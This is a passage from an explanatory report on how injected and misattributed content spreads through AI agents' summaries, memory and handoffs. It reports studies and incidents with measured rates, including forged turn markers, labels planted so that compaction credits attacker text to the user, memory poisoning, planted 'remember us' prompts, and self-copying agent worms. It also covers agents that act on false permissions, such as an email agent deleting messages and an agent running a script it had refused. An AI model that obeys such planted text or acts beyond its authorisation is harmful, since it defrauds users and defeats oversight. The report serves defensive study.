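Lee and colleagues tested a defence that repeats the user's request after every tool result to keep the agent on task. Against the attack that forges turn markers, it cut the success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 17.49% to 2.63%, or from about 166 runs to 25. But the covert rate rose from 1.48% to 2.42%, or from about 14 runs to 23, so almost every remaining success was hidden. This may be because repeating the request sends the agent back to the user's task even after it has obeyed the attacker. The defence was still a clear improvement, and in most other combinations of model and attack it lowered the covert rate too. But a company that saw only the fall in total successes would not know that its users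 had become less likely to notice the attacks that still succeeded.

The covert rate also understates the problem for false records, because a user can read a false statement planted by an attacker without realising there was an attack. In one of the study's travel examples, the attacker wanted the assistant to recommend a particular hotel, and the assistant opened its response with that recommendation. The study counts this as overt because the attacker's content is visible, but a traveller would probably take it for the assistant's own advice. Forcepoint's summaries would be similarly hard to recognise as the result of an attack, because they showed the false invoice amount but no sign of the injection.

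### Whether logs would expose the attack

The harness usually records every tool call, so even a covert attack that succeeds leaves evidence. In the banking example, the payment to the attacker's account would appear in the history as a separate call, with the recipient and the amount. Anyone who suspected a problem could find it quickly.

A normal-looking response gives the user no reason to check the session history. Dziemian and colleagues argue that these histories are also too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. They don't test this claim, and it is probably less true of a session with three tool calls than of one with three hundred. They add that developers of the leading models typically don't show users the raw reasoning.

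Software can do more of this checking than people can. One defence that Lee and colleagues tested compares each tool call with the user's request before the call runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced the success rate of the attack that forges turn markers from 32.14% to 5.37%. Anthropic checks both what tools return and what the agent is about to do. With both checks in place, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 browser scenarios, compared with 2.64% of attempts without them. In a coding test against a stronger automated attacker, 56.87% of attempts succeeded without the check on what tools returned, and every success was against an older model that takes over some of Fable 5.1's requests. The check cut the success rate to 12.80%, but at least one attack still worked in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

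Checks on tool calls work best when the harmful call looks out of place, like a payment in a session where the user only asked for a total. Such a check would let the Northfield ticket through, because the user had asked for tickets. To find the false statement, a reviewer would have to compare the ticket with the email and then ask whether anyone had phoned the supplier, which the session's log can't show.

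## How summarizing removes the source and the doubt

Anyone who checks the Northfield ticket needs to know where its claim came from and whether anyone has confirmed it. A summary can drop either or both of these facts and still repeat the claim. These four invented tickets show each combination of keeping and dropping them.

| Wording of the ticket | Source | Verification status |
|---|---|---|
| "An outside email says the change was confirmed by phone. Nobody has checked." | Kept | Kept |
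| "An outside email says the change was confirmed by phone." | Kept | Lost |
| "Change reportedly confirmed by phone. Nobody has checked." | Lost | Kept |
| "Change confirmed by phone." | Lost | Lost |

A clerk who knows the source can ask how an outsider would know about the company's phone calls, and one who knows that nobody has checked can ring the supplier. The last ticket doesn't prompt the clerk to do either. It is also the shortest, so a model writing a brief summary may well produce it.

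*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) traces part of this problem to the formats agents use to pass on work. An agent that is nearly certain and an agent that is guessing can produce the same tool call or short answer, and the next agent receives only that result. Doubt is lost in the same way when a ticket form has fields for the supplier and the account number but none for uncertainty about them.

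### What happens when the warning disappears

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much the loss of verification status changes a later decision. In this study, AI models called monitors decided whether another agent could carry out a proposed action. Hu wrote 40 risky requests, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard or approving a $9,800 invoice with no matching purchase order. Each would be acceptable with real authorisation, but if the authorisation is only a claim, a monitor should refuse the request or refer it to someone else. Another 16 were routine and safe.

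Each monitor saw every request in four versions, which differed only in the accompanying note.

| Condition | What the note contained |
|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing about authorisation |
| Marker visible | A statement, labelled unverified, that a planning agent asserts the action is authorised |
| Marker lost | A bare statement that the action is authorised |
| Verified | The same statement, labelled verified |

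The main measure is the status-loss effect:

status-loss effect = approval rate with the marker lost − approval rate with the marker visible

For the nine open-weight models, the approval rate is the average probability the model gave to approving a request. For the two models Hu accessed through a provider, it is the share of approvals among five sampled answers per request. The table gives the rates on risky requests for six of the eleven monitors.

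| Monitor | No claim | Marker visible | Marker lost | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the marker, Llama-3.1-8B approved 60% of the risky requests instead of 5%, and Qwen2.5-14B approved 98% instead of 9%. Both monitors approved the bare claim almost exactly as often as the verified one. In effect, they treated a claim of authorisation as verified unless the note included a warning.

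Five of the eleven monitors responded clearly to the warning. The other six approved most of the marked claims anyway, so keeping the warning in a handoff would have protected them very little. Qwen2.5-3B, an extreme case, approved 4% of requests that came with no claim and 99% of those that came with a claim labelled unverified.

Unlike the marker-visible note, the marker-lost note omits both the planning agent's name and the word "unverified", so the main comparison does not separate the effect of losing the source from that of losing the status. A further test of different wordings partly separates them. When the authorisation was described only as reported by the requester, approval was 19% on Llama-3.1-8B and 87% on Qwen2.5-14B. With the unverified label, approval was 5% and 16%, respectively. Naming the source therefore worked fairly well as a warning for Llama but had almost no use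 for Qwen.

Hu also added similar notes to two existing collections of harmful or unsafe requests. These notes always named a supervisor as the source and differed only in whether they were labelled unverified. Removing the label raised average approval across nine models from 22.5% to 29.8% in one collection and from 62.9% to 73.5% in the other. It is unsurprising that the effect was smaller than in the main test, since many of these requests are objectionable whoever authorises them. The 40 requests in the main test were designed to be borderline, so the largest figures apply to decisions that depend on authorisation, such as a change of bank details.

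### Where the warning gets lost

The controlled test removed the warning deliberately. To find out how often ordinary rewriting removes it, Hu examined summarisers, which turn an agent's work into a handoff note, and memory compressors, which shorten notes for storage. No attacker was involved. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, classified each output by whether it kept the claim's unverified status, weakened it, lost it or dropped the claim altogether.

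The summarisers preserved the status fairly well. Of 60 summaries from five models, 10 to 13% lost it outright, and 17% lost or weakened it. Nearly all the outright losses came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The compressors, each tested on 50 notes, did much worse.

| Memory compressor | Status lost | Lost or weakened | Kept, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44% | 46% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 56% | 44% |
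| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% | 78% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 84% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The last column is an upper limit because the remaining notes include some that dropped the claim and some on which the two judges disagreed.

Llama-3.1-8B was the worst at compression, yet none of its 12 summaries lost the status completely. The task therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model. A model that can report a doubt faithfully may still cut it when it is shortening a note. The comparison is loose, however, because the two audits used different source texts.

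Losses add up when one component feeds another. Suppose a summariser keeps the doubt in 83% of cases and a compressor keeps it in 10 to 54% of the notes it receives. If the two losses are independent, the share of claims that still carry the doubt at the end is:

- with the worst compressor, 0.83 × 0.10 ≈ 0.08, or about 8%
- with the best compressor, 0.83 × 0.54 ≈ 0.45, or about 45%

The calculation assumes, for convenience, that each component keeps or drops warnings independently of the others. Fewer warnings might survive if the summariser moves the doubt to the end of a note, where the compressor is more likely to cut it, and more might survive if some warnings are easy for every component to keep. In a combined chain that Hu ran, the exact marker was still present in 59% of the final notes, above the calculated range. But that chain processed different requests, and a search for the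 marker doesn't show whether a reader would still connect it with the claim.

The chain had a proposing agent, a Qwen2.5-1.5B summariser, a Qwen2.5-7B compressor and a separate monitor. Hu compared the monitor's decisions on notes with the marker intact to its decisions on notes that had been through the chain.

| Monitor | Risky requests approved, marker intact | Risky requests approved, after the chain | Safe requests refused, marker intact | Safe requests refused, after the chain |
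|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

After the chain, the monitors approved 57 to 81% of the risky requests. They also stopped refusing safe ones, so the warning had made them more cautious about all requests without helping them tell safe from risky. An organisation running such a chain might see the change as an improvement, because staff would complain less about needless refusals.

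### When the words survive but the warning fails

A better summariser only partly solved the problem. When Hu replaced Qwen2.5-1.5B with Llama-3.1-8B and left the compressor and the monitors unchanged, the wording of the warning survived 98% of the time instead of 59%. But the two monitors still approved 48% and 43% of risky requests, down from 58% and 53%. They had approved between 0 and 4% when the original marker was intact.

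Hu's explanation is that the warning was separated from the claim. In a typical summary, the main statement was that the action "is authorized and within policy", followed by a short remark at the end that verification was not available. The note contains all the information but reads as an approval with a minor caveat. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the chain also changed the length and tone of the notes, and with 40 requests the ten-point improvement could be noise. The gap between 43% and 4% is too large to dismiss as noise.

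Adding labels helped only partly. Hu took 15 notes that had lost their status and put an unverified tag at the end of each one. Approval fell by 15 to 27 percentage points but stayed between 41 and 69%. Putting the tag beside the claim seemed to work better, but only four of the notes still contained a claim. A separate machine-readable status field had mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B kept the field in at least 85% of its summaries, but Llama-3.1-8B kept it in only 10%, even though it always kept the same warning when it was written in ordinary prose.

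Instructing the monitor was no more reliable. Hu told six monitors to accept an authorisation only if someone had verified it. The status-loss effect disappeared on two Qwen models and grew on a third, while Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many requests that had verified authorisation. Hu concludes that the harness should store the status as data attached to the claim, outside the text that models rewrite, but does not build or test this.

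The study's main weakness is its choice of models. The nine open-weight monitors in the controlled test have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are far behind the best current systems. Larger models may summarise more carefully and request proof more often. But companies often use small, cheap models for routine work such as compressing notes, so the results are still relevant to systems whose main agent is much stronger.

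### How a stranger's line becomes the user's instruction

A summary can name the wrong source, which is worse than omitting it. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) showed that several popular coding agents can misattribute text from a web page to their user, as an instruction. The error occurs during compaction, when the harness replaces a long session history with a short summary so the agent can keep working.

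Before compaction, the harness stores the history as a list of separate messages, each with a role such as user, assistant or tool. Some harnesses pass this list to the summarising model unchanged. Others flatten it into a single text and mark each message with a plain label, such as "[User]". The *Compaction Reference* for Pi, an agent that flattens the history, explains that this stops the model from treating the history as a conversation to continue. It also shows that the finished summary has a section for requirements mentioned by the user.

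The flattening harnesses that Dabirsiaghi examined do not escape the labels. That is, they do not alter labels inside a file or web page so that the summarising model can recognise them as part of the content. An attacker can therefore write a line there that starts with the user's label. Once the harness has flattened the history, that line looks exactly like one the user typed, and the summariser, working as intended, copies it into the list of the user's requirements.

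Forcepoint's forged email thread used a similar trick with typed headers, but a very careful model could have detected that the whole thread arrived as the body of one message. In a flattening harness, ordinary program code removes that clue before the summarising model reads anything, so even a model that distinguishes roles perfectly could not recover it.

Dabirsiaghi planted the same forged approval in material for nine harnesses and ran each harness's summarising step five times with each of three models. He then used a model to judge whether each summary presented the approval as the user's own standing instruction.

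| Harness | How it passes on the history | Forged approval became the user's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Flattened text | 15 of 15 for each |
| OpenHands | Flattened text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Flattened text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Roles as separate data | 0 of 15 for each |

The rates were therefore 87 to 100% for the five flattening harnesses and 0% for the four others. Summaries from Codex and Continue often repeated the planted line too, but they presented it as something the agent had read in a document.

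Another experiment points to the forged label as the cause. With pi's summarising prompt, planted text became a user instruction 87% of the time with the label and 6% of the time without it. In a broader set of trials with the same prompt, the rate varied little by model, from 67 to 69% across models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu. The length of the history made no difference up to about 908,000 tokens, though Dabirsiaghi made only three attempts at each length.

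Keeping roles as separate data protects compaction but not every other step. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six coding-agent harnesses tested, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, could present outside text as a user's request when one agent delegated work to another.

### From a false memory to an action

A false entry in a summary does harm only if the agent acts on it. To test whether agents do, Dabirsiaghi gave them a task that required editing a certain file, along with a summary of earlier work. When the summary included the user's genuine instruction to leave that part of the code alone, the agents planned to avoid the file in 98% of cases. They planned to avoid it in 92% of cases when an attacker had planted the instruction in material the agent read, and in 6% when there was no such instruction. An attacker could use such an instruction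 to keep a reviewing agent away from a file that contains malicious code, and the agent's report might then describe the review as complete.

Agents also acted on a planted approval to run a script from the internet about as often as on a real one. With either kind of approval, they ran the script in five of five trials after a session of about 26,000 tokens, and in two of five after about 263,000 tokens. The summary of a long session mentions the approval less prominently, and the agents were then more cautious about the script.

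The summarising prompts in these experiments came from the released products, and commercial models wrote the summaries. For the flattening harnesses, Dabirsiaghi also used or reproduced their own flattening code. But the conversations were synthetic, and Dabirsiaghi called the summariser directly instead of waiting for a session to fill up. The agent that acted on the summary was a simple program with one tool and no approval prompts or other restrictions. A harness that blocks network access would have stopped this particular script.

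Only one experiment tested a complete product. Dabirsiaghi ran pi with GPT-5.6 Luna and a scripted user whose project needed setup. The agent fetched a setup guide from a simulated attacker's server. The guide contained a forged line and recommended a script, which the agent inspected and refused to run. The user then triggered compaction by hand and asked what came next. In three of six sessions, the agent ran the script it had earlier refused. In five comparison sessions that used the same guide without the forged line, the agent never ran the script.

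In one recorded session, the summary left out the agent's refusal to run a script. It kept the findings behind the agent's doubt, including that the script came over an unencrypted connection and registered the computer with an outside service. It then added that the user had approved running the script.

The result of about 50% against 0% comes from only eleven sessions. If the forged line had no effect, the three sessions in which the agent ran the script would all fall in the attacked group by chance about 12% of the time. A sixth comparison session was excluded because the agent ran the script at the start, before any compaction. The user's wording also affected whether the agent ran the script. It never did so after a bare "ok", but it sometimes did after a mildly urgent message, even without the forged line. Dabirsiaghi also kept the session short and changed a setting so that compaction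 would have something to summarise. The live test shows that the whole attack can work in a real product, but it is too small to give a reliable rate.

A further experiment suggests that keeping the doubt can protect an agent even after the source is lost. Dabirsiaghi wrote sessions in which the agent had already examined the script and refused it with detailed reasons. Most of the summaries still recorded the forged approval as the user's, but nearly all of them also kept the agent's objections, and the agent ran the script in only one of 40 attempts. The refusals in these sessions were more thorough than many real ones would be, so this result is close to a best case.

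Repeated summarising did not remove the planted text. Dabirsiaghi compacted each of 54 histories five times in a row, and the planted claim appeared in either all five summaries or none. With pi's prompt, the claim was as likely to appear as the user's instruction in the last summary as in the first. Genuine knowledge can be easier to lose. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had chains of eight agents learn the hidden rules of small games, with each agent passing the next a note of at most 300 characters. At the end, the chains did only about as well as a single agent with a full memory had done after four games.

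Most of this loss came from basing each note on the previous one. In the games with the largest losses, letting the writer see the full record recovered 70 to 82% of the loss without changing the length of the notes. Asking the writer to record evidence, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, helped very little. Liu measured what agents had learned, not whether their notes preserved sources or doubts. The two studies probably differ because a planted approval is a short, complete statement that is easy to copy, while a rule that takes several games to work out is not. Rewriting a summary from the full record would help against planted text only if the record still showed who had said what.

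### Repairing the compaction step

The simplest repair is to escape the labels before flattening. If that makes a forged label look like ordinary content, the attack should succeed about as often as the same text did without a label, which was 6% of the time with pi's prompt. Dabirsiaghi infers this from comparing labelled and unlabelled text and does not report testing a repaired harness. A more thorough repair is to stop flattening and pass the roles as separate data, as four of the nine harnesses already do.

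Instructing the summariser to ignore injected commands works less well. Gemini CLI includes such an instruction. When Dabirsiaghi tried it on flattened text, it prevented about 13% of the false attributions on a Claude model and 25% on a GPT model. A summariser can follow the instruction fully and still include the forged line, because it is only recording what the user appears to have said.

Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that runs after the summary is finished, while the harness still has the user's real messages in memory. For each claim the summary attributes to the user, a program compares the wording with those messages and with the untrusted text. If the claim is closer to the untrusted text by a set margin, the program keeps the claim but removes the attribution to the user.

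| Threshold | Genuine content wrongly demoted | False attributions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 70% |
| 0.15 | 2% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 6% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 82% |

At the recommended threshold of 0.15, the check caught 77% of the false attributions and demoted 2% of the legitimate claims. A cruder version that required an exact match with the user's words caught nearly all of them, but it demoted between 72% and 100% of legitimate content because good summaries paraphrase. The 2% figure comes from 324 claims in only four sessions. Dabirsiaghi also wrote all the test attacks before designing the check, and an attacker who knew about it could imitate the user's phrasing, so a company could probably expect to catch at most 77% of false attributions from an attacker who adapts.

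None of these repairs would stop the Northfield ticket. The false phone call doesn't need a forged label, and the ticket doesn't attribute the claim to the user, so the check would have nothing to compare.

Dabirsiaghi sent security advisories to all five affected projects before publication and reports no replies. No maintainer appears to have announced a fix by early December 2026. Pi's undated documentation describes the plain-text labels but does not mention escaping them. The published code of oh-my-pi, a package derived from Pi, joins labels and messages in the same way, so developers who build on a flattening harness can inherit the flaw.

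## Stored notes that mislead later sessions and other agents

A compaction summary is normally used only in the session that produced it. Persistent memory lasts longer, so an entry can mislead an agent weeks later, when the agent can no longer see the email or web page the entry came from. In the Northfield example, a later session copied the false phone call from the ticket into a stored note on the supplier, and that note has no effect until an invoice arrives.

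### From writing to action

A false entry does harm only if a model or a separate memory program writes it, the memory system stores it, a later request retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. Storage alone may change or remove the entry, because some systems summarise new notes, merge them with old ones or delete older entries, as *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured these steps on six models. They added instructions to ordinary documents, such as news articles and legal filings, to make an assistant store a false statement about its user. Of their 700 test cases, 500 concerned behaviour, such as a preference for a brand of drink, and 200 concerned actions, such as always uploading exported files to a certain address. They then opened new conversations without the document and made requests, half of which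 were related to the false memory.

| Step | Behaviour | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Model stores the false memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| Related request retrieves it | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Unrelated request retrieves it | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Assistant uses it after a related request retrieves it | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| All steps succeed, related request | 41–74% | 3–66% |
| All steps succeed, unrelated request | 0–1% | 0–5% |

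Each range runs from the most resistant model to the least. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the false memories about actions, which probably explains the 3% at the low end of the range for the complete attack. But when a related request retrieved such a memory, the model used it 60% of the time, so most of its protection came from not storing false memories.

The attack's success depended heavily on its wording. A simple version, which put the false memory in a fake user review, changed GPT-5.5's behaviour about 4% of the time, compared with 99.8% for wording that another model had refined over many attempts. The researchers also tried 25 of their successful attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, and 22 to 24 worked on each. This shows that the attack works on real products, but it doesn't measure how often a new attack would work, because the researchers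 chose attacks that had already succeeded.

### Why a planted entry looks harmless

Most memory systems give the model only the entries that seem relevant to the current request. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a false memory about behaviour came up for more than nine in ten related requests and fewer than one in ten unrelated ones, so someone who checked the assistant with a few general questions would probably get normal answers. An attacker can also word the entry to resemble the requests meant to trigger it, without seeing the user's memory.

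Reading the stored entries directly is only slightly more helpful. "Northfield bank details changed, confirmed by phone" looks like any other supplier note, and a reader could spot the problem only by knowing that the call never happened. *MemPoison* (2026) describes a harder case, where an attacker splits the false content among several records and plants them at different times. One note might say that Northfield is changing banks, another that the accounts manager confirms such changes by phone, and a third might give a new account number. Each is plausible by itself, and the false conclusion appears only when an agent retrieves all three to pay an invoice.

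### How long the effect lasts

Several benchmarks for attacks that cross sessions have appeared since Chu's survey. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single planted instruction through five memory systems. In the main test, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 93 sequences of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with each task in a new session. The attacker's text appeared once, in a tool result during the first session, so it could reach later sessions only through memory. In a second round, another model used practice runs to tune the text to each memory system before the test.

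| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved the text: original / tuned | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted: original / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% / 93% | 21% / 44% |
| Memora | 86% / 93% | 20% / 30% |
| Letta | 65% / 72% | 15% / 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% / 72% | 8% / 21% |
| Graphiti | 33% / 31% | 8% / 9% |

The systems differ mainly in retrieval. Graphiti stored some version of the planted text in nearly every run, but it answers searches with short statements about how people and things are related. In one run that the researchers inspected, those statements left out the instruction, so the agent never saw it, although a search of the database would have found the full text.

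Yang and colleagues also distinguished between whether the original entry survives and whether it leads to new ones. When an agent retrieves a planted instruction and follows it, the memory system records that session too, and the new record may repeat the instruction. Depending on the system, 18 to 40% of the sessions that retrieved the untuned version of the text received at least one of these later copies, compared with 37 to 63% for the tuned version. Deleting the first bad entry may therefore not end the problem. The researchers suggest that several matching entries can also make an instruction look like established practice.

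The attack worked less often when the memory was already full of harmless material. When the researchers first loaded each system with about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore overstate the risk for an assistant with months of history. But even a low rate per task can add up. With Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of the sequences.

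### Preferences planted by "Summarize with AI" buttons

Businesses have already tried to write to other people's AI memories. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies' websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

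The company's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts asked the assistant to remember entire passages of marketing copy. Free tools made the buttons easy to add, and the makers of these tools advertised them as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

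The findings are good evidence that companies were attempting this, but Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the preference or whether any recommendation changed. It found that effectiveness differed between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a manipulated assistant's advice is hypothetical.

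Tracking who said what might stop an instruction planted in an email, but even perfect tracking would not expose these prompts. The user's click sends the company's words to the assistant as a message from the user, and asking an assistant to remember something is a normal request.

### False permissions without an attacker

Agents can also damage their own memories without outside interference. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) introduced EAL-Bench, which tests whether an agent's notes accurately record who may do what. The paper cites a case from February 2026 in which compaction removed an owner's instruction that an email agent confirm before acting. The agent then deleted over two hundred messages that the owner had only wanted it to review.

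In EAL-Bench, one model reads an organisation's messages and writes notes on the current permissions. A second model receives a request and must act on it using only those notes. A ledger that neither model sees determines whether the request is allowed. In one case, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and later limits this to lunches. A purchasing-system record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model treats that category as part of the permission, and the second model orders $6,000 of refreshments.

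The results depended heavily on how the first model built its notes. It either wrote them once from the full history or updated them after each new block of messages, using only its previous notes and that block. The table shows how often the second model carried out requests that the ledger prohibited.

| Type of notes | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
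| Structured records, written once | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Free text, updated block by block | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% |
| Structured records, updated block by block | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% |

Most long-running agents have to update their notes as they work, so the higher rates are more relevant. With structured records, a program could compare the notes directly with the ledger. In finance, the worst case, the updated notes wrongly showed 45.4% of the unauthorised requests as permitted. The figure was 25.9% in procurement and 10.5% in cybersecurity.

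With a false permission in memory, the second model carried out the unauthorised action in 99.0% of 390 trials. When the researchers replaced the faulty notes with correct ones and changed nothing else, it did so once. This is strong evidence that the notes caused the errors. But the model had no other source to consult, and an agent that could ask the manager might make fewer errors. The researchers had also chosen models that followed correct notes without mistakes.

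Cerruti and colleagues traced the false permissions to two kinds of error. In procurement and finance, the first model mostly treated casual restatements as new permissions. In cybersecurity, it more often failed to save a real change, so an old permission stayed in force. In a separate procurement test, false permissions appeared for 0.5% of unauthorised requests when the history contained no restatements of an expired permission, and for 17.5% when it contained two. The rate was no higher with four restatements (13.4%).

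The agent could also treat a record of its own activity as evidence of permission. When the researchers fed a log of its decisions back into the history, the first model created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with 4 in a control test with neutral messages. It sometimes recorded a refusal as a permission. However, the main effect was that the agent refused more legitimate requests, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points.

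An attacker could exploit the same weakness. A fraudster posing as Northfield could mention an arrangement that the company had cancelled, such as accepting bank changes by email, and wait for the assistant to save it as current. A filter for instructions would find nothing, because the message would not need to contain a command or claim a new permission. The later payment would match the company's own records. EAL-Bench did not test this attack. Its misleading statements came from the organisation's own staff and systems, and a model might trust an outsider less. The cases were also synthetic, although they were meant to resemble normal work.

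### Spread from one agent to another

False content spreads between agents when one reads what another has written. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II, an early demonstration from 2024, with showing that prompts could copy themselves through AI applications. Morris II targeted email assistants that saved incoming messages and drew on them when writing new ones. An attacker could send a message containing an instruction to repeat the message, and the assistant would include it in its next email.

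*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more persistent version on agents that share chat channels and load a file of standing instructions at the start of every session. A trial counted as a success only if the attacker's text entered that file, took effect at the next start and then appeared in the agent's reply to a routine message in a new channel. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40 to 84% across five models. In all 90 further trials, the text was still in the file after five restarts.

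The researchers followed each chain for up to five transfers between agents. The text travelled furthest when agents recommended an add-on package from a public marketplace, with an average of 4.8 transfers. The average was 4.1 when they shared a link to a fixed web page and 3.0 when they had to write the text out again themselves. The wording became vaguer with each retelling, and a coordinator's directive might become a colleague's suggestion. This loss of authority weakens a command, although rewriting can make a false claim more convincing by removing doubt.

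Unlike the agents in that study, the assistants tested in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) could not message each other directly. Each simulated person had a private assistant, and content moved only when people exchanged documents and asked their assistants to read or write them. The researchers placed attack text in one document and ran each of 36 workflows, involving 3 to 12 people, twice with each of four models.

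| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's claim | Assistants that also stored the means of spreading it | Runs in which the attack passed through at least four assistants in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 76% |

With every model, some assistants kept the claim in memory but not the instruction to pass it on. These assistants may still give their own users false information for months.

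These rates depend on a service the attacker ran online. The planted text told each assistant to send new documents to the service, which returned them with a fresh copy of the attack. The assistant therefore did not have to reproduce the whole text accurately, but it still had to remember the instruction, write the claim into its draft and contact the service. A company that blocks unknown outside services would stop this version of the attack. In a test without the service, the text degraded with each transfer.

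The attack was expensive to develop against the stronger models. The researchers needed 4,002 test runs to find wording that spread reliably on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. Self-copying text can also arise without anyone designing it by hand. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has reported that while it was training its models against attacks, injections emerged that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. OpenAI observed no effect outside simulated tools.

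### A simple model of spread

All of these experiments used instructions designed to spread. The false phone call in the Northfield ticket contains no such instruction, but people and agents copy useful facts anyway. A simple formula estimates whether a false claim will multiply:

new contaminated records per record = sessions that read it × share that repeat the claim × share of those that store it

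Suppose five later sessions read the Northfield note, 40% of them repeat the claim in their writing, and half of those save it as a new record. Each false record then produces 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 new one on average. Small changes in this average above or below 1 have large effects. In the table, the first record's direct copies are the first generation, their copies are the second, and so on. All the numbers are invented.

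| Sessions that read it | Share that repeat it | Share of those that store it | New records per record | Records in the fifth generation | Total by then, with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | about 10 | about 26 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.03 | about 2 |

Zhang and colleagues made a similar estimate for their worm. They assumed that every agent has five contacts and multiplied that number by each model's success rate to project 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per agent in each round of contact. They expect real spread to be slower, partly because people in the channels might notice and step in.

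*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports measurements from larger simulations that started with 30 assistants and three contaminated documents. Assistants that the attack reached early passed it on to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. That average later fell below 1 because few clean assistants remained. The formula doesn't account for this drop because it treats every reader as still clean.

The average also hides how unevenly claims spread. In the same simulations, 53% of the affected assistants did not pass the attack on, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. An average of 1 could describe an organisation where most false notes go nowhere but one popular document misleads a whole department. Shared systems make such wide spread more likely. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), private memory limits the scale of an attack,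 whereas a shared store or a summariser that serves many agents can affect all of them at once.

The formula also leaves out time. In one of the larger simulations, a run of at most 60 steps, a document was still misleading new readers 41 steps after an assistant wrote it. That document and the chains it started accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory gives little protection while such a document is in circulation, because the assistant may read it again. The formula also ignores corrections that reduce the spread, such as a clerk phoning Northfield and deleting the note.

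Finally, the formula counts records, not damage. A note on Northfield that never spreads can still cost the company an invoice payment if the session that pays the invoice reads it. A false preference for a brand of drink could reach every assistant in the building and cost almost nothing.

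## Why people accept false content from an AI assistant

The clerk in the Northfield example could stop the fraud by phoning the supplier once before paying. Research on how people use automated systems gives reasons to doubt that the clerk will call.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that automation bias caused in settings such as aviation before current AI tools existed. People acted on a system's incorrect advice, and they overlooked problems the system failed to flag. The clerk would make the first error by paying because the ticket reads "confirmed by phone". A manager would make the second by missing a deadline that the assistant left out of its summary.

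The report also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Phoning a supplier to check an AI's claim takes much more effort than closing the ticket, so people may be less likely to do it.

### Nine tasks with a manipulated assistant

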